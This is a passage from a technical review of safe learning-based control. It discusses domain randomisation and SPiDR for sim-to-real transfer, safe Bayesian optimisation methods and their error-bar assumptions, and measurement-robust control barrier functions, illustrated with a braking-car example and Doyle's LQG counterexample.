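The last assumption requires randomness in the motion. Without it, two tilts that lead to even slightly different next states give probability distributions that do not overlap. With Gaussian noise M is finite, but the loss can still be large. If the initial tracking error shifts the next state by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the two distributions differ by about 0.04. With q = 0.9, the bound then loses 40 percentage points before the policy first changes its command. If the policy keeps changing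 its command, D also grows with the length of the run. Rabiei and colleagues guarantee safety only for a finite time because, unless the noise is bounded, a controller generally cannot keep a randomly disturbed system in its safe set forever.

Rabiei and colleagues trained a policy to fly a simulated drone to a target on the edge of the permitted area. They then tested it on the full model from 100 starting states for each of many settings of the low-level controller. Violations occurred only when this controller was both slow (a natural frequency of at most 5 radians per second) and poorly damped (a damping ratio of at most 0.6). The other settings had no violations, but with 100 starting states each, their true failure rates could still be as high as about 3%.

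The experiment supports the link between tracking and safety but does not test the size of the bound. The paper does not compare any failure rate with a computed bound, and the drone's equations of motion contain no noise, so M is not finite for them. The theorem is more useful for design, where it supports using a fast low-level controller, limiting sudden changes in the command, and training with a stricter safety limit than the full machine needs.

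### Why averaging over simulators is not enough

Domain randomisation is a popular way to prepare a policy for an unknown machine. The training program varies the simulator's parameters, such as mass and friction, and the policy learns from all the variants. In safe reinforcement learning, the policy usually has to keep the average cost over the variants below a limit.

Suppose five simulated cars can brake at 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 m/s². If a policy starts braking from 10 m/s at 11.2 m from a wall, only the weakest car hits it. The collision rate averaged over the five cars is 20%, so the policy satisfies a limit of 20%. But the real car has only one braking rate, and if that rate is 4 m/s², the car hits the wall on every approach, at about 3.2 m/s.

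A limit of zero would remove this problem for the five simulated cars, but it would still guarantee nothing about a real car that differs from all five.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that domain randomisation can fail even if every simulator is almost right. In its example, a policy chooses once between two actions. Each action leads either to a state that earns a reward and incurs a cost at every later step, or to a state with neither. In all the simulators, the first action leads to the costly state with probability 0.5 + ε and the second with probability 0.5. In reality, both probabilities are higher by ε. The cost limit allows a probability of at most 0.5 + ε, so the policy that earns the most reward in simulation takes the first action and exceeds the limit in reality.

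The trained policy chooses the first action because it has the higher reward and just meets the limit in simulation. In reality, the action exceeds the limit, with a cost of 5.4 against 4.95 when ε = 0.05 and the discount factor is 0.9. The second action would have been safe. Maximising reward pushes the policy right up to the limit, where any underestimate of the cost makes the real cost too high. Using the worst case over the simulators instead of the average would also fail, because the simulators are all identical.

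### A penalty for disagreement between simulators

As and colleagues also show how much to add to the simulated cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γ L_C/(1 − γ) × average mismatch.

The mismatch is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state. For models without randomness, this is the distance between the two next states. L_C limits how steeply the expected future cost changes with the state. The resulting bound resembles the bound Lk/a for barrier functions, except that it limits only the expected cost. With γ = 0.99, the new bound multiplies the mismatch by 99 L_C.

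A designer who knew the largest mismatch for each state and action could add the corresponding penalty to the cost during training. The resulting policy would then meet the limit in reality, provided some policy can meet it with the penalty included. Since nobody knows the mismatch, SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization) estimates it from the disagreement among several simulators that predict the next state for the same action. It adds the variance of their predictions, multiplied by a weight λ, to the cost. The policy thus learns to avoid situations where small changes in the simulator's parameters greatly change the predicted next state.

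Disagreement between simulators is an imperfect substitute for their mismatch with reality. If all the simulators assume that brakes respond at once, they will agree with each other and all be wrong about the delay. To rule this out, As and colleagues assume that the predictions always differ by some minimum amount and that reality is close to the simulators' combined prediction. Even then, their bound on the mismatch contains a term for the remaining gap to reality, and this term does not shrink as the number of simulators grows.

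### Results in other simulators and on real robots

In their first tests, As and colleagues moved policies from one simulator to another in six tasks. In five, they varied properties that had been fixed in training, such as a pole's length, a walking robot's friction, or the damping and mass of a robot that had to avoid hazards. In the sixth, they trained a race car policy with a simple model that leaves out tyre forces and tested it with one that includes tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics.

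SPiDR kept the cost within the limit in all six tasks. Neither training in a single simulator nor ordinary domain randomisation did so in any of them. RAMU, an earlier method that makes the cost estimate more pessimistic, performed about as well as SPiDR on the four balancing and walking tasks. On the race car, only SPiDR met the limit.

The hardware tests used a small remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The car's safety limit covered how hard it hit obstacles and whether it left the arena. The Go1's safety limit covered the number of steps in which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range. Both robots ran policies trained only in simulation, with five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1. Ordinary domain randomisation met the limits in simulation but clearly exceeded them on both robots, while SPiDR stayed within them. SPiDR's caution even helped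 the car, because the faster policies often overshot the target.

Two simpler remedies did not work on the race car. In simulation, As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but domain randomisation still broke the cost limit in the test. On the real car, they trained with stricter cost limits. This lowered the real cost, but not enough, even with a training limit of zero, which the algorithm failed to reach. A stricter limit also applies equally to all states, whereas SPiDR's penalty is concentrated where the simulators disagree.

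The choice of λ weakens the claim that no real-world data are needed. As et al. recommend starting on the real robot with a large value and reducing it until the measured cost approaches the limit. The first run is safe only if the initial value is large enough, and the engineer has to guess it from knowledge of the simulator.

Han and Feng (2026) independently tested SPiDR with exact costs in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*. They trained policies in 2,048 simulated environments and tested them in 64 new ones with different dynamics. In the first task, a robot must reach a goal without touching hazards, and in the second, a car follows another vehicle. The "robust" method trains against deliberately disturbed observations.

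| Method | Goal task, limit 10: training | Goal task: test | Driving, limit 20: training | Driving: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No variation in training | 9.70 | 29.62 | 19.27 | 30.98 |
| Domain randomisation | 9.63 | 35.92 | 15.38 | 21.58 |
| Robust | 9.76 | 24.07 | 21.03 | 27.80 |
| SPiDR | 9.95 | 11.20 | 15.55 | 18.53 |
| Han and Feng's method | 9.46 | 8.86 | 14.00 | 16.80 |

In the goal task, every method met the limit in training, but three of the five exceeded it by a factor of two or more in testing. Domain randomisation did worse than training without variation. SPiDR went slightly over the limit, though by less than the reported spread of ±1.65. Han and Feng used a different learning algorithm and different test environments, so these results do not contradict the earlier ones. They also saw the robot trained with SPiDR sometimes stop completely to avoid further cost, and its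 average reward was 43, compared with 83 for domain randomisation.

Han and Feng's own policy earned 50 and stayed within both limits. It uses its first observations in the new environment to infer which kind of simulator the environment resembles, and it acts more cautiously until it has enough observations. Their safety argument assumes that the real environment belongs to the range of environments used in training, so it doesn't cover a fault that none of the simulators includes, such as a brake delay.

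## Bounding the model error from data

Data from the real machine can reveal errors that all the simulators share. But the machine has to act to collect these data, and a bad action could crash it. A cautious learning algorithm therefore puts error bars on each uncertain quantity and takes only actions that would be safe even at the worst values within those bars. Determining how wide the bars must be is difficult.

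### Error bars from a Gaussian process

Suppose a car always starts full braking 20 m from a wall, and an engineer wants to find the highest speed v at which it still stops in time. Each trial measures f(v), the distance left between the stopped car and the wall. The true function is f(v) = 20 − v²/8, so the limit is 12.6 m/s, but the engineer doesn't know this. In the one trial so far, at 8 m/s, the car stopped 12 m from the wall.

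Gaussian process regression estimates f at the untried speeds. It starts from a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values of f at two speeds are correlated. From the trials it then computes a mean μ(v), which is its best estimate, and a standard deviation σ(v), which is small near tried speeds and grows with the distance from them. The error bars are

μ(v) ± β σ(v).

With the popular squared exponential kernel, the correlation between two speeds that differ by Δ is ρ = exp(−Δ²/(2ℓ²)). Let the length scale ℓ be 4 m/s, and let the mean before any trial be zero with a standard deviation of 10 m. After one precise measurement of 12 m at 8 m/s, the mean at another speed is 12ρ and the standard deviation is 10√(1 − ρ²). At 10 m/s, the mean is 10.6 m and the standard deviation is 4.7 m. Error bars of β = 2 standard deviations then run from 1.2 m to 20 m and contain the true value of 7.5 m. At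 11 m/s, the lower end is −4.1 m, so the car might hit the wall.

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015 with many variants, uses such bars to search for the best setting of a machine. One step goes as follows:

1. Compute the error bars from all trials so far.
2. Put every setting whose lower bound meets the safety threshold (here f ≥ 0) into the safe set.
3. Within this set, mark the settings that might be the best and those whose trial might enlarge the set.
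4. Try the marked setting with the widest bars, and add the result to the data.

If the engineer considers only speeds from 8 m/s upwards, the safe set now ends at 10.2 m/s, and the next trial takes place there. With β = 4 it would end at about 9.2 m/s. (The original SafeOpt also uses a known limit on the slope of f to extend the safe set, which many later versions leave out.)

### The assumption inside β

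If f were a random draw from the Gaussian process, bars with β = 2 would contain its value at any one speed about 95% of the time. But the car has one fixed f, and safety requires the bars to hold at every speed and after every trial. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend computing β from a theorem that ensures this with probability at least 1 − δ. When the regression uses the true noise level s, the formula is

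β = B + √( ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

K contains the kernel's values for all pairs of trials, so a computer can evaluate the square root. The problem is B, which must be an upper bound on the norm of f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions built from the kernel.

This norm measures a function's complexity. Under a squared exponential kernel with a prior standard deviation of 1, a function that falls from +1 to −1 over one length scale has a norm of at least 2.3. If it falls that far over a quarter of the length scale, the norm is at least 8.1. A bound on the norm therefore rules out sharp drops between trials.

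Engineers know masses, friction and braking strength, but nobody knows how to turn this knowledge into a value for B. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways to express the norm. Some give only lower bounds, and others help intuition, for example by describing the norm as an energy that penalises rapid oscillation. Under the squared exponential kernel, no polynomial except zero has a finite norm on an interval, so no B is large enough even for the car's simple formula, 20 − v²/8. Other kernels give it a finite norm.

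Programmers can't safely find β by trial and error either, because a value that is too small may cause the crash that the algorithm should prevent. In practice, they pick a constant. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that every earlier SafeOpt implementation they know of does this, usually with β = 2.

### How often β = 2 fails

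To test this choice, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β = 2, the function went outside the error bars at some point in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, which is close to the largest possible for this average. The bars must therefore fail in most data sets for some functions and in very few for others, and an engineer with one machine cannot tell which kind of function the machine has. The test was demanding, since the data came from only a quarter of the range on which the bars had to hold, but SafeOpt also has to rely on the bars at settings far from its data.

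When the error bars fail, SafeOpt may try unsafe settings. On one function, it did so in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. The table covers all 100 functions, with 10,000 runs per function and 20 trials per run. Final performance is the recommended setting's distance above the safety threshold, as a share of the best possible.

| Version | Could not start | Unsafe runs, all functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
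|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With the correct norm, the share of unsafe runs stayed well below the theorem's limit of 1%. With a guessed norm of 2.5, the worst function's share was 13 times that limit. Guessing high is safe but often useless, because the error bars become so wide that the search cannot begin.

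### Limiting the slope instead

The last row is the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO). It replaces the norm with two numbers: L, the most that f can change per unit of distance between two settings, and E, the largest possible measurement error. After measuring y at setting x, LoSBO adds a new setting x′ to the safe set only if

y − E − L |x′ − x| ≥ 0.

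The proof is that the true value at x is at least y − E, and f can fall by at most L |x′ − x| between x and x′. The Gaussian process still helps choose promising settings within the safe set, but its errors can no longer make a trial unsafe.

Suppose the engineer knows that each extra metre per second adds at most 3.5 m to the stopping distance, and that the distance measurement is off by at most 0.2 m. The trial at 8 m/s then shows that speeds up to 11.4 m/s are safe. A second trial at 11.4 m/s leaves 3.8 m and extends the safe set to 12.4 m/s. But if the tyres start to slide above 11 m/s, f may fall much faster than the rate L, and the vehicle may hit the wall in the second trial.

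LoSBO's zero violations in the table follow from the theorem, because Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true functions and added 10%. The experiment shows that LoSBO searches well when L is right, but it doesn't test what happens when L is wrong. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that engineers take L from physics or detailed simulations and judge for themselves whether the value is reliable. That seems reasonable for many machines, since a slope at least has a physical meaning. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object that both L and E are usually unknown. Measuring L on the machine doesn't solve this, because the measurement trials would already have to be safe.

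### Estimating the norm from data

PACSBO still uses the norm but estimates it from data. The algorithm generates random functions that fit the measurements so far and computes their norms. A neural network then proposes a value for B, and the algorithm accepts this value if it is at least the average of these norms plus a margin for sampling error. In an example with a true norm of 1, the minimum acceptable value fell from 5.7 with 5 samples to 1.7 with 50.

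The new assumption is that the random functions' average norm is at least as large as the true norm. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, especially if the true norm is large, the samples are few, and the designer has set too narrow a range for the random functions' coefficients.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version with a proof of safety for the whole search. The proof assumes that the true norm is one more independent draw from the distribution that produced the random functions' norms. The algorithm can then sort 1,000 of these norms, discard the largest ones (nearly 80) and use the next one as B. With 99% confidence, a new draw exceeds this value with a probability of at most 10%. The calculation uses the same binomial sum as Lin and Bansal's test with tolerated failures. Combined with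 a 1% allowance for noise, the 10% bound guarantees with a probability of about 89% that the search has no unsafe trials.

The estimate was too low for only 2 of 200 test functions. However, these were random functions of a similar kind, so the result is weak evidence about real machines, whose functions come from no known distribution. Tokmak and colleagues concede that their assumption amounts to a prior belief about f. Still, the algorithm tuned a real pendulum's balancing controller for 30 iterations without an unsafe trial.

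Unlike a fixed guess, the estimate can improve. In a simulated example with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings with B = 1 and did not find the best setting in time with B = 25. The new algorithm found the best setting safely. It also estimates separate norms for small regions around the trials, where f is often smoother than in the unsafe regions the algorithm never visits.

### Accepting a set rate of violations

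It is possible to assume nothing at all about the shape of f by giving up the promise that every trial is safe. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, guarantee only that the share of unsafe trials stays below a chosen rate. Their algorithm keeps a counter c and updates it after each trial:

c ← c + η(error − α₀)

The error is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η is the step size, and α₀ follows from the chosen rate. β grows with c and becomes infinite once c reaches 1. The algorithm may then use only the settings that the engineer knew from the start to be safe. These cause no errors, so c falls again. c therefore never rises far above 1, which limits the number of unsafe trials for any f.

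The guarantee depends on this retreat to known safe settings and on learning after every trial whether it was safe. If that feedback is noisy, the engineer must also know a bound on how often large noise occurs, and the limit then holds only with a chosen probability. With 100 trials and a rate of 10%, the algorithm may try ten unsafe settings. That may be acceptable where an unsafe trial wastes a little time or money, but not where it could crash a car into a wall.

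### Learning the dynamics while acting

The same error bars can surround the prediction of the next state. The constant k, the largest prediction error in the barrier condition, then becomes βσ(x, u), which varies with the state and action and shrinks as data arrive. Two recent methods use such bars to stay safe while they learn. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) requires every plan to be safe for all dynamics functions within the bars. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) checks only a finite sample of these functions. Both methods guarantee safety with high probability, but under different assumptions and definitions of "safe".

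| | Vignola and colleagues | Prajapat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Known norm bound on the error of a prior model | Known norm bound on the dynamics |
| Noise | Gaussian | Never larger than a known size |
| Smoothness | Limited slope of the prior model and kernel, needed only to prove near-optimal performance | Limited slope of the dynamics and policies |
| Safe start | A policy that is safe for all dynamics the prior allows | A set of states in which the controller can stay and move around under all plausible dynamics |
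| Meaning of "safe" | Expected cost per episode below a limit | No constraint violation at any time step |

Vignola and colleagues draw many random dynamics functions from a Gaussian process and look for a policy that meets a slightly stricter cost limit in all of them. If one of the samples is close enough to the true dynamics, the policy meets the original limit on the true system. The number of samples needed to get one that close grows at least like exp(nB²/2) for n state variables, where B is the norm. With one state variable, B = 10 as in Fiedler's experiments, and a 1% risk of missing the true dynamics, the number exceeds 10²². Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples work in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover so few.

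In two simulated balancing tasks, the method stayed within the cost limit throughout training, whereas a version that checked only the mean prediction violated it in both. The experiment with a real remote-controlled race car used an ensemble of neural networks instead of the Gaussian process, and the ensemble was first trained on recorded drives. The car improved on its initial policy and stayed within its limit on the energy lost in collisions. This result is encouraging, but it comes from three training runs, and the proof does not apply to the ensemble.

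The method of Prajapat and colleagues needs no resets between attempts. Every plan must keep the machine within the constraints and end in the known safe set under all plausible dynamics. Under at least one of those dynamics, the plan must also visit a state where the error bars are wide. The machine either reaches that state and gets a useful measurement, or ends up somewhere else, which shows that the model was wrong along the way. Both outcomes shrink the error bars, and after a finite number of plans the machine can no longer safely reach any informative state.

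The noise limits the final accuracy. The learner also cannot discover safe behaviour that lies beyond an unsafe region. For example, if a machine vibrates dangerously at medium speeds and runs smoothly at high ones, a learner that starts slowly will never find the high speeds.

Both methods assume that the dynamics stay the same during learning, which is wrong for a drone in gusty wind. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) retrain a neural network twice a second to predict the difference between the model and the real drone. They set error bars from the network's recent errors, using the conformal prediction that Lin and Bansal applied to value functions. Newer errors count for more, because ordinary conformal prediction requires that the order of the data doesn't matter, and in a flight it does. The filter then applies the barrier condition to the worst case within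 the error bars. The method assumes limited slopes in the dynamics and the trajectory instead of a norm bound. With it, a 38-gram quadrotor flew a figure of eight past two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s.

The stated probability is hard to translate into the safety of a whole flight. The controller acts 100 times a second, so error bars that hold with 99% probability at each step would fail about once a second on average. A single failure might not cause a crash, because the barrier condition pulls the drone back afterwards, but several in a row might.

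### What data cannot rule out

Vignola and colleagues call safe exploration without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed". Suppose the engineer has tried the car at 8 and 10.2 m/s and is considering 11 m/s. The results fit the true function, 20 − v²/8, but they fit equally well with a second function that has the same values at both tried speeds and drops below zero at 11 m/s. A learner that relies on the data alone must make the same choice in both cases. If it tries 11 m/s, the car hits the wall in the second case, but if it rules out 11 m/s, it must rule out every other untried speed for the same reason.

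Even with more trials, the same problem remains at every untested speed, whether between the tested speeds or beyond them. A limit on the norm or the slope excludes the second function if the drop is sharp enough. The prior of Tokmak and colleagues makes that function improbable, and Zhang and colleagues allow for a few such crashes. There are no data before the first trial, so each of these searches needs a safe starting point. Even repeating a trial is safe only if the brakes have not worn since.

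Data can show that an assumed L or B is too small, but no finite number of trials can prove that either is large enough, because the steepest drop may lie at a speed that nobody has tried. For example, if two trials 1 m/s apart differ by 6 m and the measurement error is at most 0.2 m, L must be greater than 3.5. The norm of the estimated function can also show that B is too small, since it typically approaches the true norm from below.

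## How noise in the measured state breaks the guarantee

The proof assumes that the controller checks the barrier condition at the true state, but a real controller checks it at an estimate x̂ computed from sensor readings. Even if every check succeeds, the true state can be outside the safe set while the estimate is inside it.

### Small sensor errors in front of the wall

Suppose the car's distance sensor reads 0.5 m too long. The filter then computes a margin of ĥ = h + 0.5, the same margin as when the network had learned a stopping distance 0.5 m too short. With a = 1, a car at 10 m/s again hits the wall at 2.2 m/s, even though it passes every check.

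A speed error of similar size has a larger effect. If the speed sensor reads 10 m/s when the car is moving at 10.5 m/s, the filter starts full braking 10 m from the wall. The car needs 10.5²/10 = 11.03 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 3.2 m/s. This effect grows with speed. An error of 0.5 m/s reduces the margin by about 1 m at 10 m/s and 2 m at 20 m/s.

If the speed reading stays 0.5 m/s too low, the computed margin eventually turns negative, but too late. The true margin is already −1.03 m, and full braking only keeps it there. The computed margin exceeds the true margin by less as the car slows, so it falls from zero to −0.05 m in the first step of braking, and after that no action passes the test.

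Requiring the computed margin to stay above the largest possible error doesn't restore the guarantee, because the barrier condition can't ensure that the margin stays above any given level. The condition uses a next state predicted from the current estimate, and the next estimate can differ from that prediction because the sensor error has changed.

### A condition that covers every possible state

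Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, solve this by requiring an action that is safe for every state the machine could be in, given the sensor reading. In continuous time, the barrier condition is ḣ ≥ −αh. Let r(x) be the rate at which h changes without any control, and p(x) the amount by which one unit of control changes that rate. The condition at the true state is then

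r(x) + p(x)u + αh(x) ≥ 0.

The controller can evaluate the left side only at x̂. Suppose the true state is at most a distance ε from x̂, and that r, p and αh change by at most L_r, L_p and L_h per unit of distance. Moving from x̂ to x can lower the first term by at most L_r ε, the second by L_p ε|u| and the third by L_h ε. The condition therefore holds at the true state if the controller chooses u so that

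r(x̂) + p(x̂)u + αh(x̂) ≥ ε(L_r + L_h + L_p|u|).

If such a u always exists, h is called a measurement-robust barrier function. Applying such a u keeps the true state in the original safe set, not just in an enlarged one. The bound ε can vary with the sensor reading, and when ε = 0 the condition reduces to the ordinary one.

The right side grows with |u| because measurement noise makes the effect of the control action uncertain. For the car, h = d − v²/10 gives r = −v and p = v/5, so the effect of braking on the margin depends on the speed. If the speed is uncertain by 0.5 m/s, each m/s² of braking adds 0.1 m/s of uncertainty to ḣ.

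Suppose the distance is exact, the measured speed is off by at most 0.5 m/s, the car never exceeds 10.5 m/s, and α is 1 per second. Then L_r = 1, L_p = 0.2 and L_h = 2.1. At full braking the left side is ĥ, and the right side is 0.5 × (1 + 2.1 + 0.2 × 5) = 2.05. A car with a measured speed of 10 m/s must therefore keep at least 12.05 m from the wall, although 11.03 m would be enough.

Most of the extra metre comes from bounding each term separately. Under full braking h stays constant at any speed, so the errors in r and pu cancel exactly, but the condition adds them. Dean and colleagues also give the exact version, which takes the worst case over all possible states at once, but it is hard to verify and to build into a fast optimisation program. The version with separate bounds is a convex problem that a computer can solve at every control step.

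### When no action passes

The car cannot brake harder than 5 m/s², so no action passes the filter when ĥ is below 2.05 m. This can happen during a safe stop. If the car starts braking at ĥ = 2.05 m with a constant speed error of 0.5 m/s, the computed margin falls towards 1.05 m as the car slows. The filter's problem then has no solution, even though the car would stop a metre from the wall.

Stronger brakes do not always help. Each extra unit of control adds |p(x̂)| to the left side and L_p ε to the right. If |p(x̂)| is no larger than L_p ε, more control never helps, and the machine must be safe enough without any. For the car, this happens at readings of 0.5 m/s or less.

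Dean and colleagues turn this into a limit on the permissible error. The function h is measurement-robust if the error at every state in the safe set is less than the larger of

|p(x)| / (2L_p) and (r(x) + αh(x)) / (2(L_r + L_h)).

At 10 m/s, the first expression allows the car a speed error of up to 5 m/s. This is far too much for a real car, and is correct only under the theorem's assumption that the brakes have unlimited strength. In practice, programmers often add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the safety condition at a high penalty when no action can satisfy it. The program then always returns an action, but that action may not satisfy the condition.

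*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) deals with limited controls directly. Its method predicts a backup manoeuvre from the estimated state and requires a margin that covers the estimation error at every moment of the manoeuvre. With full braking as the backup, the car's margin would in principle only have to cover the error of about 1 m in its stopping distance.

For linear systems, *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) estimates only the quantities that appear in the barrier condition instead of the full state. It also uses a one-sided error bound, which makes sense because underestimating the car's distance to the wall does not endanger the car.

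Large margins can also trap a robot. *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (Van Dolderen, 2025) shows a robot that stops in front of a passable gap because the margins around the obstacles on either side close it. The paper's filter uses a smaller error bound where the robot's sensors work well. It also uses the slopes near the robot instead of the steepest slope anywhere. In narrow gaps, it ignores the steepest of these nearby slopes and limits the robot's speed. In simulation, the filter reduced conservatism by up to 68.5% without collisions.

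Ignoring steep slopes voids the worst-case guarantee. Van Dolderen argues that using the steepest local slope in the filter restores it, but he computes the slopes from sampled pairs of states, and the sample can miss the steepest one.

### Tests on a Segway

Dean and colleagues tested their condition on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that must balance. The safe set limited its pitch angle and pitch rate. In the first test, the measured pitch was always 0.2 too low, presumably in radians, which would be about 11 degrees. Starting from the same state, the Segway left the safe set with the ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the measurement-robust one.

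In the second test, a learned model estimated the position and pitch from camera images. The ordinary filter failed again and the robust one succeeded, but the largest estimation error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound of 0.2, so the theorem's guarantee did not strictly apply to that run. In addition, the slope constants were calculated from a grid of sampled states, so they were estimates rather than proven bounds.

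In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) ran the first hardware test. They drove a Segway forward at its maximum speed of 1 m/s, and the filter had to keep it from passing a line 2 m from the origin. A camera system estimated its position. They compared these estimates with motion-capture data to choose an upper bound of 0.4 m on the position error, and they treated the speed and pitch measurements as accurate. To make sure a balancing Segway could always stop in time, they combined the robust condition with a one-second backup manoeuvre.

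With the ordinary filter, the estimated position never crossed the line, but the real Segway crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter, both the estimated position and the real Segway stayed on the safe side. This shows the problem clearly, but Cosner and colleagues report only one such comparison. The 0.4 m error bound comes from data, so later errors may exceed it.

### A controller that needs no error bound

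Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, object that a measurement-robust barrier function may not exist even when an ordinary one does. Their alternative treats the estimation error as an error in the control. A controller k that acts on the estimate applies k(x̂) instead of k(x). Suppose these differ by at most w. The designer chooses two positive constants, γ₁ and γ₂, and builds a controller that would satisfy ḣ ≥ −αh + γ₁|p| + γ₂p² if it knew the true state. On the real machine, the control error can reduce ḣ by at most |p|w, so

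ḣ ≥ −αh + γ₁|p| + γ₂p² − |p|w.

If w is at most γ₁, the last three terms add up to at least zero, and the original safe set stays forward invariant. If w is larger, their sum can't fall below −(w − γ₁)²/(4γ₂), so h can fall as low as −(w − γ₁)²/(4αγ₂). The condition for input-to-state safety contains only the quadratic term, so in general it guarantees only that an enlarged set is forward invariant, even for small errors.

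The designer can build this controller without knowing w, and needs a bound on the error only to determine which of the two guarantees applies. Such a controller exists whenever an ordinary barrier function does, provided the control is unlimited, which it is not for the braking car. Choosing γ₂ also involves a tradeoff, because a larger value can make the controller react more steeply to changes in the estimate. The same sensor error then causes a larger control error w.

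### Noise without a maximum

All these guarantees hold for errors up to a known size. But engineers often describe sensor noise with a normal distribution, which puts no limit on the size of an error. A designer can then only choose a margin that the error rarely exceeds.

Suppose the measurement error has a one in 100,000 chance of exceeding the margin at each step. A controller that runs at 50 steps per second takes 180,000 steps in an hour, so the error exceeds the margin 1.8 times per hour on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of this happening at least once in an hour is 83%. With a margin of two standard deviations, a common choice, the error exceeds the margin on the dangerous side in 2.3% of steps, or about once a second.

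The induction proof breaks whenever the noise exceeds its assumed bound, so the designer can only guarantee safety for a limited time and with a certain probability. If the noise exceeds the bound with probability q per step, the risk over K steps is at most Kq. For q = 0.00001, this limit reaches 100% after 100,000 steps, which is about 33 minutes at 50 steps per second. No fixed q above zero gives a useful limit for unlimited time.

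If the noise is normally distributed, extending the guarantee to a longer period requires only a little more margin. To keep the risk of noise exceeding the margin below 1%, the margin must be about 5.3 standard deviations for one hour and 6.8 for 10,000 hours. But these figures depend on the extreme tail of the distribution, which engineers can hardly measure. For example, a distance sensor that misses a glass wall is wrong by metres, even if its usual noise is small.

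Noise that averages zero can still be dangerous. Suppose a car takes 20 distance readings during a stop, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The largest overestimate is 0.37 m on average. If the policy coasts whenever the filter permits coasting, the car can lose nearly that much margin, and later underestimates do not restore it because full braking only keeps h constant.

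Averaging several readings reduces random noise, but it doesn't remove a constant offset and it introduces a delay. The average of 25 readings at 50 per second gives the car's position about a quarter of a second ago, and at 10 m/s the car has moved 2.4 m since then. Estimators therefore use a dynamics model to predict the present state. The best known is the Kalman filter, which combines the model's prediction with each new reading, weighting the two by how uncertain they are. The estimate is less noisy, but its accuracy also depends on the model being right.

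### An optimal controller loses its margins

In the 1970s, control theorists discovered how serious this dependence can be. For a linear system with a quadratic cost, they can compute the optimal controller exactly. If this controller receives the true state, it tolerates large modelling errors, remaining stable even if the machine responds to commands half as strongly as the model predicts, or any number of times more strongly.

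In practice, engineers combined this controller with a Kalman filter. Each is optimal for its own task, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the combination has no guaranteed stability margins.

His counterexample has two state variables, one control and one noisy measurement. Let m be the real strength of the control divided by its strength in the model, so m = 1 if the model is right. Let f be the size of the controller's gains, which set how strongly it reacts to the estimate, and let d be the size of the Kalman filter's gains, which set how strongly the estimate reacts to the measurement. The system can be stable only if

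1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df).

Both f and d are always greater than 4 in this example, so the machine becomes unstable if its control is 6.25% stronger than expected, and often at a smaller increase. If the designer penalises control effort less or assumes larger disturbances, f or d grows and the increase the machine can tolerate shrinks towards zero. Engineers had often made these changes to make their controllers more robust.

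The system becomes unstable because the Kalman filter predicts the effect of each command with the wrong strength, and the controller then reacts to the resulting error in the estimate. *doyle counterexample*, a later note, gives figures for one version of the system. With the true state, the system stayed stable however much stronger the control was than expected, and the phase margin, which measures tolerance to delay, was 61.8°. With the estimate, the control could be only 6% stronger than expected, and the phase margin was 9°.

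Doyle proposed adding fictitious noise when designing the Kalman filter, which makes the filter less optimal but possibly more robust. Doyle's result concerns stability rather than safe sets, but it means that a controller's tolerance to model error, established with the true state, may not hold when the controller uses an estimate.

Exact optimisation can also be sensitive to small measurement errors. In a recent experiment, Clement and colleagues, whose stored-plan filter was described earlier, added noise to the measured joint positions and speeds of their simulated robot arm. Errors of at most 1 milliradian (0.06°) and 1 milliradian per second reduced the success rate of exact model predictive control by 49 percentage points. The neural networks trained to replace it, running without the filter, kept their success rate of 91.3% even with ten times as much noise.

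So a smaller approximation error does not always make a controller more reliable. Clement and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that when the true state is feasible, the optimiser may still find no solution from the noisy measurement, while a network always returns an action. Failures in this test include solver failures and missed targets as well as constraint violations, so the 49 points are not a collision rate.

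### Policies trained up to the cost limit

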